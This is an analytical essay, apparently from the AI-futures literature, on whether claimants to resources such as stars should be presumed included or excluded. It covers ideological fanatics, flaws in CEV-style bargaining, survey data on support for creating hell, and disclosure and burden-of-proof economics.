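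Althaus and colleagues use "fanatics" to mean people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. Strong conviction alone does not make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King Jr. held radical views for his time, but he stayed open to evidence, sought allies of every race and opposed violence.

Most people want only a few wrongdoers to suffer, and only for a while. Fanatics may think that everyone who disagrees with them deserves to suffer forever. In a survey for the essay, some people in each of the six countries wanted to create a hell if none existed, and someone who controlled a star and had advanced technology could build one.

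### What would fanatics bring to the table?

People who want to include everyone hope that many viewpoints will help humanity discover moral truth, or at least find principles that survive criticism from all sides. Althaus and colleagues answer that fanatics make this less likely because they are already certain and, even after reflection, would want to fix their values permanently and silence everyone else.

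Learning more may not change fanatics. CEV also takes into account who people wish to be, but a fanatic may wish to be more devout. The essay describes a hypothetical theocratic ruler in 2040 who has had thousands tortured and executed, and who obtains a superintelligent AI that serves his considered wishes. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. He might prefer that it reshape the world to make his beliefs true. Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were humble enough to doubt themselves, but a group wouldn't need that humility to use a finished system it had stolen.

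Fanaticism may also prevent the trade between rival groups that supporters of inclusion hope for. A society can be both blissful and wise, but no society could satisfy both Nazis and Jews, because the Nazis wanted there to be no Jews. Fanatics may want every star and regard any compromise as treason. In 1995 a Jewish extremist, Yigal Amir, assassinated Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, for being willing to give up land that Amir considered sacred. Even fanatics who would trade may object to so much that others have little to offer them. For example, one strict religious study group in Saudi Arabia in the early 1990s banned its members from watching the Smurfs.

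This is a good reason to refuse known fanatics, but both defaults already do that. For claimants with unclear reports, the argument can support exclusion only by raising the cost ratio, r. A star full of tortured people could easily be more than 18 times as bad as a disappointed community, which is enough to favour exclusion in the example of 1,000 claimants. But it could also be 1,000 times as bad, and then the body should refuse even claimants whose reports clear them, including the people who made the argument.

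A defender of exclusion can reply that presuming exclusion would improve the reports. If communities can get a star only by proving themselves benign, they have a strong reason to open their schools and archives, which would make a report that clears them more reliable. This helps when communities can be honest about their plans, but it doesn't help much in judging the plans their great-grandchildren will make.

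A reader who commented on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that a test for fanaticism would not have excluded Genghis Khan, whose armies killed enormous numbers of people to build an empire but did not consider their enemies evil. The reader thinks the real danger is unequal power, because even a kind ruler's values may change later, and would rather make sure that people can defend themselves. Althaus answers that mere conquerors do not want to make anyone suffer for ever and would usually be willing to trade. That is a reasonable argument for worrying most about fanatics. But the deciding body is judging what a community would do with a star over thousands of years, and the reader is right that this depends only partly on the community's present values.

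Althaus and colleagues warn against trying to remove every trace of fanatics' power, because the attempt would itself risk conflict. They also note that many followers of fanatical movements are ordinary people looking for meaning, and that many fanatics can reform. Their first choice for a future constitution is a universal ban on deliberately inflicting extreme suffering.

### How a few haters could win a vote

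Hostile people can also distort a bargain among everyone else. Thomas Cederborg explained how in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). In that version, every living person has a delegate who represents their considered wishes, and the delegates negotiate and vote on what a powerful AI system will do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested this method for one person unsure which of several moral theories to follow. The delegates must bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote, with an option that has 1 per cent of the votes having a 1 per cent chance of winning. No lottery takes place, but the pretence stops a narrow majority from ignoring everyone else.

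Suppose a tiny group of fanatics believes that all other people are heretics who deserve the worst possible punishment. The fanatics' delegates vote for that punishment because even a few votes seem to give it some chance of winning. The heretics' delegates fear that chance, so they offer a deal. If the fanatics give up the maximum punishment, nearly everyone will vote for a lesser one. Both sides prefer this to leaving the outcome to chance, but the lesser punishment can still be atrocious. Cederborg imagines the system creating a million billion new minds for each heretic, designed so that this heretic will care about them as much as possible, and torturing them for a million billion years. The heretics' delegates would accept even that if the system could devise something far worse.

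In a note added to Arbital's page on CEV in 2023, Yudkowsky agrees with the criticism and gives a simpler version. Suppose that 1 per cent of people would create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and an empty universe 0, hell is worth −100. Choosing a dictator at random gives everyone else a 99 per cent chance of heaven and a 1 per cent chance of hell, which is worth

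0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

The other 99 per cent would therefore rather have an empty universe than the lottery, and would give up almost everything to avoid it.

In general, if a fraction f of people would create a hell that is h times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery is worth 1 − f(1 + h) to everyone else. It becomes worthless when f reaches 1/(1 + h).

| People who would create hell | How bad hell is, compared with how good heaven is | Value of the lottery to everyone else | Most that they would give up to avoid it |
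|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 times | 0.89 | 11% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 times | 0.899 | About 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 times | −0.01 | Everything |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times | −0.001 | Everything |
| 1 in a million | A million times | −0.000001 | Everything |

So when hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, the haters can demand about 100 times their share of the population, up to all of it. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), a later essay by Cederborg, gives the general rule that people get more bargaining power the more harm they want to do. Bostrom's original proposal mostly avoids this problem, because it would be very odd for someone to take seriously a moral theory that called for torturing their other moral theories. But among billions of people, some will certainly want to hurt others.

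### Is the lottery to blame?

The natural reply is that nobody has to use a lottery. How much the haters can demand depends on the fallback, which is what happens if the parties fail to agree. If the haters would get nothing without a deal, they have nothing to threaten anyone with. Yudkowsky likewise concludes in his note that a random dictator is the wrong fallback.

But other simple fallbacks have similar faults. In 2018 MacAskill suggested dividing the universe equally among ten billion people, with perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and letting them trade. Althaus and colleagues think he has since become more pessimistic about such plans. If 1 per cent of the owners built hells, and each galaxy of hell was 100 times as bad as a galaxy of the other owners' heavens was good, the total value would again be negative (0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01). This bad outcome would be certain, whereas under the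 lottery a bad outcome was only a risk. A presumption of inclusion would have the same result if it let holders do whatever they liked with their shares.

Cederborg also rejects simply dropping the lottery, because a united majority of 51 per cent could then do anything to the other 49 per cent, even if it only mildly preferred to hurt them. In ordinary politics such a majority would worry about civil war, but a sufficiently powerful AI system would remove that worry.

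Adding up how strongly people feel doesn't solve the problem either. Some methods first rescale each person's scores so that everyone's scores vary by the same amount. This gives enormous power to someone who wants exactly one future and regards all others as equally worthless. Suppose there are 10²⁴ possible futures, and this person gives one of them a score of 1 and the rest 0. The standard deviation of those scores is about 10⁻¹², so rescaling it to 1 raises the score of the favored future to about a trillion points above the rest. An ordinary person whose scores are spread evenly would have only about 3.5 points between the best future and the worst. Eight billion ordinary people would therefore have about 28 billion points between them, far fewer than the one person's trillion.

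Another fix would allow only deals that leave nobody worse off than if there were no AI system. Cederborg grants that this would rule out hurting heretics. But he thinks no deal would meet the condition, since somebody among billions will consider it a moral outrage for any such system to let heretics go unpunished, and would rather have no system.

He may overestimate how many people would refuse every offer. Suppose a fanatic lives with four heretics, and a machine can bake ten cakes. The fanatic gains 1 from each cake he eats and loses 1 from each cake a heretic eats. If he gets six cakes and each heretic gets one, he gains 2 and each heretic gains 1, so everyone is better off. The deal is unfair because the fanatic gets extra cake for being spiteful, but nobody is tortured. It fails only if somebody cares so much about punishment that no amount of cake would satisfy them. And if one person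 in eight billion can block everything, it is more sensible to overrule that person than to exclude every claimant whose report is unclear.

Cederborg prefers a rule that ignores a wish about another person unless it shows concern for that person's well-being or that person agrees to have it counted. Fanatics could still take part, and their wishes about their own lives would count, but their wish to punish heretics would not. The rule handles the original example well, but it protects only the people whose wishes the system consults. The children of the star community do not exist yet, so their parents' plans for them would need some other check.

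These repairs suggest that how people make decisions matters more than who takes part. But designers make mistakes. The faulty version of CEV appeared on Arbital in 2016, and Yudkowsky added his correction only in 2023. He also wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot such a flaw is not smart enough to carry out the proposal, and he included himself among those who might fail. A defender of exclusion can therefore treat it as a second safeguard, because having few haters take part helps if the rules turn out to reward hatred. This safeguard has a serious drawback if most of the people it keeps out are benign, as in the example of 1,000 claimants.

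### Paying people not to be cruel

The haters in Cederborg's example want other people to suffer, but people who are indifferent to suffering may also threaten to cause it to get something in return. In Forethought's essay on convergence, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe Bob, who cares a great deal about animals, and Alice, who doesn't but threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob would probably think the world would have been better without Alice.

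If Alice carries out her threat, the loss can be far out of proportion to the resources she uses, and its size depends on one's moral view. Suppose the future contains a million units of resources. People use 99 per cent of them well, producing 1 unit of value from each, and spend the other 1 per cent carrying out threats. The table shows the total value if each unit spent on threats does 1 or 100 units of harm.

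| How the moral view adds up value | Harm of 1 per unit | Harm of 100 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on total value | 980,000 | −10,000 |
| Harm subtracted from good first, then a cap of 1,000 on the result | 1,000 | −10,000 |
| Good and harm counted separately, each with a limit of 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Good and harm counted separately, with a limit of 1,000 on good only | −9,000 | −999,000 |

On the second view, more happy lives add nothing beyond a certain point. If people with this view weigh harm no more than good and subtract it before applying the cap, they have little to fear from threats, because the remaining good still far exceeds the cap. If they count good and harm separately, happiness beyond the cap cannot make up for any of the suffering. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that most of the views they consider are sensitive to threats being carried out, and that people should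 try hard to prevent this, even at considerable sacrifice. A view with no limit on value does well in the table only because the table assumes that everyone else uses their resources in the way that is best by that view's standards, which MacAskill and Moorhouse consider unlikely.

Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. The people with the best values may be the least willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit they have not studied threats in depth. Little public work on the subject exists, partly because writing about threats may prompt people to make them.

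There is a strong argument against giving a star to anyone likely to use it for blackmail, since the star would supply the means. A community of 40,000 on Earth can threaten very little, but with a star it could threaten to create and torture billions of minds, 300 light-years from anyone who could stop it.

Yet a test of values may not identify future blackmailers. Alice has nothing against animals, and she might describe a pleasant world if asked what kind she wanted. Whether she threatens to hurt them depends on her scruples and on whether blackmail works. If she knew that everyone would refuse to give in, she would have no reason to make the threat, whereas a sincere sadist would hurt the animals anyway. Excluding people for their values therefore works better against sadists than against people like Alice, who are better deterred by laws and a firm refusal to give in. MacAskill and Moorhouse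 are not sure that rival groups would agree to a legal system that reliably stopped threats, or that it would last. Without a lasting system of this kind, the body would have more reason to be careful about whom it gave a star.

### Which mistake lasts longer?

Defenders of exclusion also point out that wrongly including a value system may be irreversible. According to Althaus and colleagues, internal protest has never overthrown any of history's most totalitarian regimes. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. A ruler with superintelligent AI could watch everyone, and one who never aged could rule indefinitely. Outsiders might not care enough to intervene, just as the United States did not enter the Second World War until late 1941. They might also be unable to help, because defence could be much easier than attack across interstellar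 distances. North Korea has deterred enemies with far larger economies partly because it could do them so much damage.

But a wrongful exclusion can be permanent too. If both mistakes last a million times as long, both become a million times as bad, and r stays the same. Irreversibility therefore favours exclusion only if inclusion is harder to undo than exclusion.

It often will be. Suppose the star community has an unclear report, so its chance of being abhorrent is 5.2 per cent, and r is 10 if either mistake is permanent. If a permanent wrongful exclusion counts as a loss of 1, admitting the community now has an expected loss of 0.052 × 10, or 0.52, while refusing it for ever has an expected loss of 0.948. If those were the only options, the body should admit it. But suppose the body could wait a century and would then know for certain whether the community was abhorrent, and a harmless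 community would lose 1 per cent of the star's value to it by waiting. The expected loss from waiting would be only about 0.009, so the body should refuse for now, even though refusing for ever is worse than admitting at once.

The argument from irreversibility is strongest when it supports only a temporary refusal, but it then depends on the deciding body learning something while it waits. Some evidence will arrive with time, such as how a community treats members who leave and whether its second generation keeps the founder's harshest rules. Evidence about how the community would behave with a star of its own and no neighbours may never arrive. If it doesn't, a body that requires it will keep postponing the decision, and the refusal will in effect be permanent.

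A refusal can also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Another group may settle the star, or the community's children may marry outsiders and forget the founder's law, leaving nobody to apply again. The groups already admitted will probably run any later review, and they may have grown used to having the stars to themselves. Forethought's essay lists early lock-in among the things that could prevent a very good future even if nearly everyone came to want one.

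Delay may also make agreement harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that people who bargain while they are still fairly poor may be content with comforts and leave most of the universe to others. Once they are very rich and have all the comforts they want, they may start competing for galaxies.

The body also cannot leave the whole question to a long period of reflection. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that somebody must first decide who takes part in the reflection. The case for waiting therefore applies to the decision about the star, but not to the decision about who joins the debate.

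### A reason to fight

Presuming exclusion could also provoke the kind of conflict it is meant to prevent. Suppose a faction has a 10 per cent chance of winning a war for the stars. It values complete control at 100 and getting nothing at 0, and war would subtract 5 from either outcome. If the body refuses it any share, fighting has an expected value of 10 − 5 = 5, so the faction has a reason to fight even though it will probably lose. A guaranteed share worth 6 would be enough to keep the peace.

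Harmless groups would also have a reason to try to take control before being inspected. If inspectors were no more accurate than in the example of 1,000 claimants, a group that knew it meant no harm would still face a 50% chance of getting nothing under exclusion.

Althaus and colleagues expect that whoever first develops a superintelligent AI system that does what they want will have extraordinary power to shape the rules for dividing space. A group that expects to be excluded under anyone else's rules therefore has a strong reason to join the race and take risks to win it. CEV was partly an attempt to remove this motive. Arbital explains that animal-rights activists would not need to seize control of the system to protect animals, because the strong wishes of a few people could outweigh the weak wishes of many. But haters also have strong wishes, so they could exploit the same rule.

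The danger is greater if the deciding body is about to become too strong to resist. A declining state may attack a rising rival because it cannot trust the rival to keep its promises once the rival is stronger, and groups with unusual values would be in the same position. The body might promise to review refusals fairly, but nobody could hold it to that later, so these groups would have a reason to fight before it became too strong.

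A defender of exclusion can answer that fanatics may fight no matter what they are offered. They tend to overestimate their chances, often because they think God or history is on their side. In 2014 the militant group ISIS had perhaps $2 billion a year when it took on a coalition supported by the United States, which was spending hundreds of billions on its military. Fanatics' promises are also less credible than their threats, because they believe the people they are dealing with deserve punishment. Hitler signed a non-aggression pact with Stalin in 1939 and invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. If the body gave such a group a star to keep the peace, it might only arm the group for a later war.

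This is a good answer about fanatics, but the default also excludes harmless groups with unclear reports, most of which would presumably have kept the peace in return for a star.

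## How many claimants would be abhorrent, and could they be identified?

The example of 1,000 claimants used a made-up figure of 5 per cent for the share who were abhorrent. In that example, the deciding body did better to presume exclusion only if a wrongful inclusion was more than about 18 times as bad as a wrongful exclusion. Nobody has measured the real percentage because there are no actual claimants yet, and the closest evidence is a survey about hell.

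### Who would create a hell?

For *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and kept the answers of 1,084, about a third. They excluded anyone who failed either of two attention checks, gave an implausible age or did not say they had answered with complete honesty. They also asked what share of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and what share deserves unbearable pain forever, and excluded anyone whose two figures added up to more than 110 per cent.

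People rated three statements on a seven-point scale. The first said that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. The second said that the world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever. The third said that the respondent would create such a system if they could.

Because many people contradicted themselves, the main results count only those who agreed with the statement, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity (more than 80 million people) deserves such pain forever.

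| Statement | US, Britain and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

The extra conditions removed many people. In Pakistan, 51 per cent agreed that we should create hell, 25 per cent also chose "forever", and 10.5 per cent met all three conditions. Some of those removed may have answered carelessly, and others may have wanted hell only as a threat. Pakistan's figure is the least reliable, since only 13 per cent of respondents there passed the checks.

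Althaus and colleagues warn that answers to abstract hypothetical questions are notoriously unreliable. People on survey sites earn more by answering quickly, and some may have treated the question as a chance to express disapproval of evil people. Professional translators worked on the questionnaire, but its words may still mean different things in different languages. The samples weren't representative. A stricter selection of 748 people gave similar but somewhat less punitive answers.

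The gap between countries calls for caution because the researchers recruited Americans and Britons through one company, Prolific, and people in the other four countries through another, Positly. The choice of company could matter a great deal. Among Americans, 39 per cent of those on Prolific called themselves atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14 per cent of a separate sample from Positly. Part of the difference between Turkey and Britain may therefore be a difference between the two companies' volunteers.

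### From an answer to a base rate

Even an honest answer is weak evidence of what someone would do with a star. Agreeing with a statement takes little effort, but building a hell would mean designing it, choosing the victims and keeping it running while they begged for mercy. Most people would have many chances to change their minds. But Althaus and colleagues point out that a powerful AI system could make acting almost as easy as answering, if it asked people what they wanted and did it. They suspect that the airmen who bombed Hiroshima could not have killed its people by hand.

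The survey also misses people who would do serious harm for other reasons. Someone might find hell barbaric and still fill a star system with suffering digital workers because their labor is cheap.

The same essay separately estimates that there are 500 million to a billion ideological fanatics, or 6 to 12 per cent of humanity. This estimate rests mainly on surveys about support for ideological violence, such as the death penalty for leaving a religion, and the essay stresses that the total depends on where one draws the line. The table shows how the break-even ratio would change if each figure were the base rate among claimants and the investigators were as accurate as before.

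| Assumed base rate | Abhorrent claimants | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5% | 18 |
| Fanatics worldwide | 6–12% | 15 to 7 |
| "Create hell" in the US, Britain and Pakistan | 11–14% | 8 to 6 |
| "Create hell" in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey | 19–25% | 4 to 3 |
| A tenth of the "create hell" group in all six countries | 1.1–2.5% | 86 to 37 |

Taken at face value, the survey strongly favours exclusion, because the body should then presume exclusion even if a wrongful inclusion is only eight times as bad as a wrongful exclusion. But if only one in ten of these people would act on their answer, the survey favours inclusion. Where 14 per cent of people give such answers, more than a third of them would have to act for the base rate to pass 5 per cent, and no survey can show whether they would.

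Claimants may also be communities rather than individuals. Suppose that 14 per cent of people would build a hell and that everyone belongs to one of 1,000 equally large communities, each ruled by majority vote. If the 14 per cent are spread evenly, they control no communities. If they live only with one another, they control 140. If they form a bare majority wherever they live, they control nearly 280. An even spread is unlikely, because people who share an unusual creed tend to settle near one another, but the same survey is consistent with anything from zero to nearly 28 per cent of communities choosing to build a hell.

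### Would reflection cure them?

Even people who sincerely want a hell now might stop wanting it after learning more. Several writers on the forum LessWrong have argued about how often that would happen. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum, started the dispute with *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026). He thinks Putin has done terrible things, but would probably want a universe full of flourishing people if he no longer had to fight for power and could become wiser and learn any fact.

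Habryka argues that dictators commit many of their worst acts to stay in office, by paying off cronies and crushing rivals, and that Putin probably doesn't enjoy faking elections for its own sake. He also thinks people exaggerate the wickedness of foreign leaders. In his view, reaching the top of a government takes far more competence than cruelty, so he guesses that Putin is crueller than about 90 per cent of people, but not a one-in-a-million monster. He adds that even dictators have friends, and people they love and wish well.

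Habryka takes the desire for revenge most seriously. A ruler who hates a man called Bob might torture him forever, along with a thousand other enemies. Their suffering would be dreadful, but tiny compared with the good in a universe of happy people. To outweigh that good, the ruler would have to create trillions of new Bobs to torture, and Habryka thinks very few people would want that. He is over 90 per cent confident that Putin would not, though this figure is a guess.

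Readers objected that some people enjoy terrorising others, not just being admired. Habryka had suggested that someone who loses a false belief would lose the cruel wishes that depend on it. One reader replied that a zealot who learned there was no God might still think a just world needs a hell. Another was more hopeful and suggested that a sadist mainly wants the feeling of power and could have it without real victims. Habryka doubted this because most people want more from life than pleasant feelings.

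In his replies, Habryka accepted that his case would be harder to make if many people had a lasting preference for false beliefs, and he wondered whether a survey could find out. Althaus and colleagues had already collected some evidence. About 20 per cent of people in Western countries do not think their beliefs should depend on evidence. In Pakistan, over 90 per cent say that religion is always right when it conflicts with science. These figures describe what people think before any reflection, so they cannot show which views would survive it, but they weaken the case for Habryka's optimism.

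He also argues that someone fanatical enough to ruin the future could hardly keep power, because rulers need to think clearly. Hitler, Stalin and Mao are hard to reconcile with this view. Althaus and colleagues describe how such men kept their dogma out of areas where they needed to be realistic, such as weapons and political manoeuvring. Competition for power also would not filter out the fanatics among claimants, because a sect's founder who is granted a star never has to outwit a rival government.

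Another participant answered in May 2026 that many individuals' extrapolated values would probably be quite bad. A further contributor thought the result could depend on what a person did first. If Hitler first learned economics, sociology and psychology, he might discover that Jews had not caused Germany's troubles and give up his hatred. But if he first gained the power to modify his own mind, he might fix the hatred so that no fact could remove it. The original account of CEV partly allows for this, since it considers the different ways a person's wishes might develop and acts only where they agree, whereas a real community with a star would develop in only one of those ways.

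The same contributor guessed that between 5 and 50 per cent of people value other people's suffering for its own sake, even after reflection. Other readers guessed about 1 per cent, or less than 5 per cent. Nobody offered data. Used as base rates, these guesses cover almost the whole range in which the choice of default matters, because the break-even ratio would be 95 at 1 per cent and just below 1 at 50 per cent.

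Even if Habryka is right, his conclusion would help claimants less than it seems to. He compares Putin's considered wishes with an empty universe or one shaped by inhuman values, but the deciding body has to compare a claimant with whoever else would get the star. A ruler who made billions of people happy and tortured a thousand enemies forever might improve on an empty universe, yet many people would call that abhorrent. A community might also never do the reflection that considered wishes require. If its founder's law forbids the books and arguments that would change its members' minds, the body would be giving the star to the values they hold today.

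### Who holds the evidence?

A community knows its own values best, but it has a strong incentive to describe them favorably. The deciding body can see only what people say and what they have done so far.

What people say can reveal abhorrent values. Hitler set out his racial theories and his support for violence in *Mein Kampf*, almost ten years before he took power. Lenin called in 1906 for "a desperate, bloody war of extermination". Althaus and colleagues conclude that history's worst dictators were probably fanatics long before they ruled. But these examples are all men who went on to rule. To know how far violent writing predicts violence, the body would also have to count people who wrote pamphlets calling for violence but never hurt anyone. Revolutionaries also published such views to win followers, whereas a community that wanted a star would hide them.

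Membership of a movement is also a poor guide to a person's beliefs. The Chinese Communist Party has over 100 million members and is officially materialist, but the Pew Research Center found in 2023 that 40 per cent of them believed in feng shui. Althaus and colleagues guess that only 5 to 25 per cent of members are true believers. On that estimate, a body that excluded every party member would mostly exclude people who had joined for a better job.

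A psychological test would do little better. In the survey, people who scored higher for sadism were more likely to want a hell, but the correlation was only 0.25, so differences in sadism account for about 6 per cent of the variation in answers. The respondents had no reason to lie, but anyone who wanted to build a hell would lie if their answer decided whether they received a star.

Past conduct is harder to fake, but it shows only how people behave under the pressures they faced. Habryka uses this point to defend Putin, arguing that he might behave better without rivals. The same reasoning counts against the community that wants a star, because police could have intervened at any time during its thirty peaceful years on Earth.

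One suggestion in the dispute was that how decently a person has behaved may matter less than whether they are traumatised, have certain unusual psychological traits, or belong to an extreme spiritual movement. This was an impression not based on any study, and a body that acted on it would refuse some people because they had been abused.

### When silence is bad news

Claimants who hold the best evidence may reveal it if withholding it would hurt them enough. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed how this could work. In the simplest version, from Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a salesman knows several facts about a product. He may reveal or hide any of them, but he can't lie, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or because the law punishes false advertising. If revealing facts is free and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the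 buyer should respond with "extreme skepticism" and assume that whatever the salesman hides is very bad. The salesman then does best to reveal everything.

Suppose three communities have complete and honest records of how they treat their members. If the deciding body could read the records, it would give 11 stars to the kind community, 4 to the strict one and none to the cruel one. Without the records, it cannot tell the communities apart.

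1. If all three stay silent, the body gives each of them the average, which is 5 stars.
2. The kind community can do better by opening its records, because it then gets 11.
3. The body now knows that a silent community is either strict or cruel, so it gives silent communities an average of 2 stars.
4. The strict community opens its records to get 4 stars instead of 2.
5. Only the cruel community is still silent, so the body knows what it is and gives it nothing.

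Economists call this process unravelling. The body only has to draw the right conclusion from silence, and never has to force anyone to speak or catch anyone lying.

The process can stop halfway if proof is expensive. Suppose that opening the records costs each community the equivalent of 3 stars, for translators, lawyers and inspectors' travel. The kind community still speaks, because 11 minus 3 is 8. The strict community would be left with only 1 star, so it stays silent and receives 2, as does the cruel community. The high cost of proof has therefore shifted stars from the strict community, which is harmless, to the cruel one. If proof cost the equivalent of 10 stars, even the kind community would stay silent, and the body would again give everyone 5.

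Forgery does more damage. If anyone can produce a perfect set of false records without effort, all three communities will look kind and the records will be worthless. To prevent this, the effort of forgery and the risk of punishment must together outweigh the 11 stars a cruel community could win. But once a body has handed over a star 300 light-years away, it may find it hard to punish a forger there.

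Harmless communities may have other reasons to keep quiet. Some have no records, because they are poor or distrust writing. If the body is extremely sceptical and cannot tell a community with nothing to show from one that is hiding something, it will punish both. A community may also fear that the body will use what it learns to drive a harder bargain. If the community's papers show that it would accept one small star, subject to inspection, the body will probably offer only that.

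A claimant's silence is suspicious only when the claimant must know the answer. A community knows how many people left last year and whether it let them take their children, so the body can reasonably hold a refusal to answer against it. The body can't infer anything from a community's silence about what its great-grandchildren will want, because the community doesn't know.

A presumption of exclusion can change the break-even ratio because it gives claimants a reason to prove they are harmless. Suppose that half of the 456 harmless claimants with unclear reports do so, and that none of the 25 abhorrent ones can. Switching from inclusion to exclusion then adds only 228 wrongful exclusions and still prevents 25 wrongful inclusions. The break-even ratio falls from about 18 to about 9, which makes exclusion the better default over a wider range. If 12 of the 25 abhorrent claimants can forge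 the same proof, however, the switch prevents only 13 wrongful inclusions, and the ratio rises to 17.5.

The body could presume inclusion and still get some of this benefit by requiring claimants to open their records and treating a refusal as a reason for suspicion.

### The claimants who never apply

A default also affects how people live before they apply, and whether they apply at all. Louis Kaplow, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, focuses on such effects in *Burden of Proof* (2012). He argues that lawyers should set the standard of proof by asking what people will do once they know it, rather than how likely the person in court is to be guilty, as they usually do. If courts convict on less evidence, fewer people will commit harmful acts (deterrence), but fewer will also do harmless or useful things that a court might mistake for harmful ones (chilling). For example, a surgeon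 who fears a mistaken lawsuit may turn away the sickest patients.

The right standard then depends on facts that can't be learned from the evidence in a single case, such as how many people are close to changing their minds and how much good or harm they would do. If an act is terrible and easy to deter, and few harmless acts resemble it, weak evidence should be enough. If the harm is small and hard to deter, and fear of a mistaken verdict would stop many useful acts, courts should demand very strong evidence.

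The decision about a star concerns future conduct, unlike most of Kaplow's cases. He treats decisions of this kind, such as those on licences, mergers and new drugs, separately, and says the authority should weigh how likely harm is against how much good or harm would follow. The break-even ratio works the same way, so his argument doesn't replace it, but it does show that the ratio will be wrong if claimants react to the default.

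Communities could react by changing how they live. With the investigators in the example, an abhorrent community has a 60 per cent chance of a star under a presumption of inclusion and a benign one has a 98 per cent chance, so becoming benign raises a community's chances by 38 percentage points. Under a presumption of exclusion, the chances are 10 and 50 per cent, a difference of 40 points. Exclusion is much harsher but gives communities hardly any more reason to reform.

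An economic model in *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* helps to explain this. It shows that the standard of proof in common-law countries, such as England and the United States, may give people the strongest incentive to behave well, even though it does not minimise expected errors. The incentive depends on how much good behaviour changes the verdict. Good and bad communities receive unclear reports almost equally often, so refusing everyone who has one punishes both alike. Kaplow thinks that earlier models of this sort are too narrow, because they cover only people deciding whether to do harm and leave out the harmless activities that people avoid for fear of a mistaken verdict.

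Claimants could also react by not applying. Suppose that an application costs a fifth of what a star is worth to the claimant, and that claimants know their own chances. Under inclusion, everyone applies. Under exclusion, abhorrent communities have only a 10 per cent chance, so they don't apply, while benign ones have a 50 per cent chance and still do. But if a fifth of the benign communities are poor, and an application costs them three-fifths of what a star is worth to them, they would apply under inclusion, where their chance is 98 per cent, but not under exclusion, where it is 50 per cent.

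| Default and reaction | Wrongful inclusions | Wrongful exclusions | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presume inclusion, everyone applies | 30 | 19 | – |
| Presume exclusion, everyone applies | 5 | 475 | 18.2 |
| Presume exclusion, abhorrent claimants stay away | 0 | 475 | 15.2 |
| Presume exclusion, abhorrent and poor benign claimants stay away | 0 | 570 | 18.4 |

Deterrence lowers the ratio, which favours exclusion, while chilling raises it. With these invented numbers the two effects almost cancel, but they need not in reality. The result depends mostly on whether cruel communities give up more easily than poor ones. A fanatical sect that believes God has promised it the star may apply whatever its chances, in which case exclusion would discourage only harmless communities.

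Chilling can also affect communities that are years away from applying. Parents who expect their community to need a clean record may give up harmless customs that outsiders find odd, and leaders may silence members whose opinions would look bad in a file. The Brethren in Devon gave up some harmful practices to qualify as a charity, but a community that had done nothing wrong might also give up part of its way of life to qualify. A count of wrongful refusals would miss these losses, so a body that presumed exclusion would have to consider them as well.

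Counting mistaken decisions can also make a successful default look useless. Kaplow describes a legal system that deters every harmful act and occasionally convicts by mistake. Everyone it convicts is innocent, so it is the worst possible system when measured by its ratio of correct to mistaken convictions. Similarly, in the third row of the table, a critic who read the body's files would find 475 refusals, all of harmless communities, and no record of the 50 cruel communities that never applied.

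## Must there be one default for every claimant and every use?

So far the deciding body has only been able to grant or refuse a claimant a star to use as the claimant likes. It could instead give the claimant a star but forbid torture there, or give it a vote now and a star later. These arrangements split the question into parts, and the body can choose a different default for each.

### Everyone in, some acts out

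Under a use-based limit, every claimant gets a share, but nobody may commit any act on a short list, such as creating beings in order to make them suffer. Althaus and colleagues favour one such limit, a ban on deliberately inflicting extreme suffering. David Dalrymple (davidad) has outlined a more formal version for powerful AI systems. He would look for a precisely stated property, Q, which guarantees that some of the worst things stay limited and that everyone keeps certain basic goods, such as enough resources to live at least as well as before, instead of trying to work out what humanity ideally wants. He compares this to the history of law, in which increasingly formal bright lines around clearly bad acts seem to have made such acts much rarer.

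A use-based limit reduces the harm from each wrongful inclusion, though not the number of wrongful inclusions. In the earlier example, a benign claimant produced 10 units of value with a share, other people would have produced 8, and an abhorrent claimant did 50 units of harm, so r was 58/2, or 29. If the limit prevents nine-tenths of the harm without reducing what benign claimants produce, r falls to 13/2, or 6.5. The break-even value for the 1,000 claimants was about 18, so the limit changes the better presumption from exclusion to inclusion.

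Benign claimants will usually lose something under the limit, because they must obey the list too. A body that presumes inclusion admits 30 abhorrent claimants and 931 benign ones. The list prevents 45 units of harm by each abhorrent claimant, or 1,350 in total, so it is worth having only if each benign claimant loses less than about 1.45 units. They could easily lose more under a long list. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives the example of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries have made illegal, though a hedonist might consider them the best things money can buy.

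A ban on creating miserable beings should require much less sacrifice. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that humanity can thrive without producing terrible lives. They expect people with many different moral views to support limits on mass-producing misery, even if humans lose something as a result.
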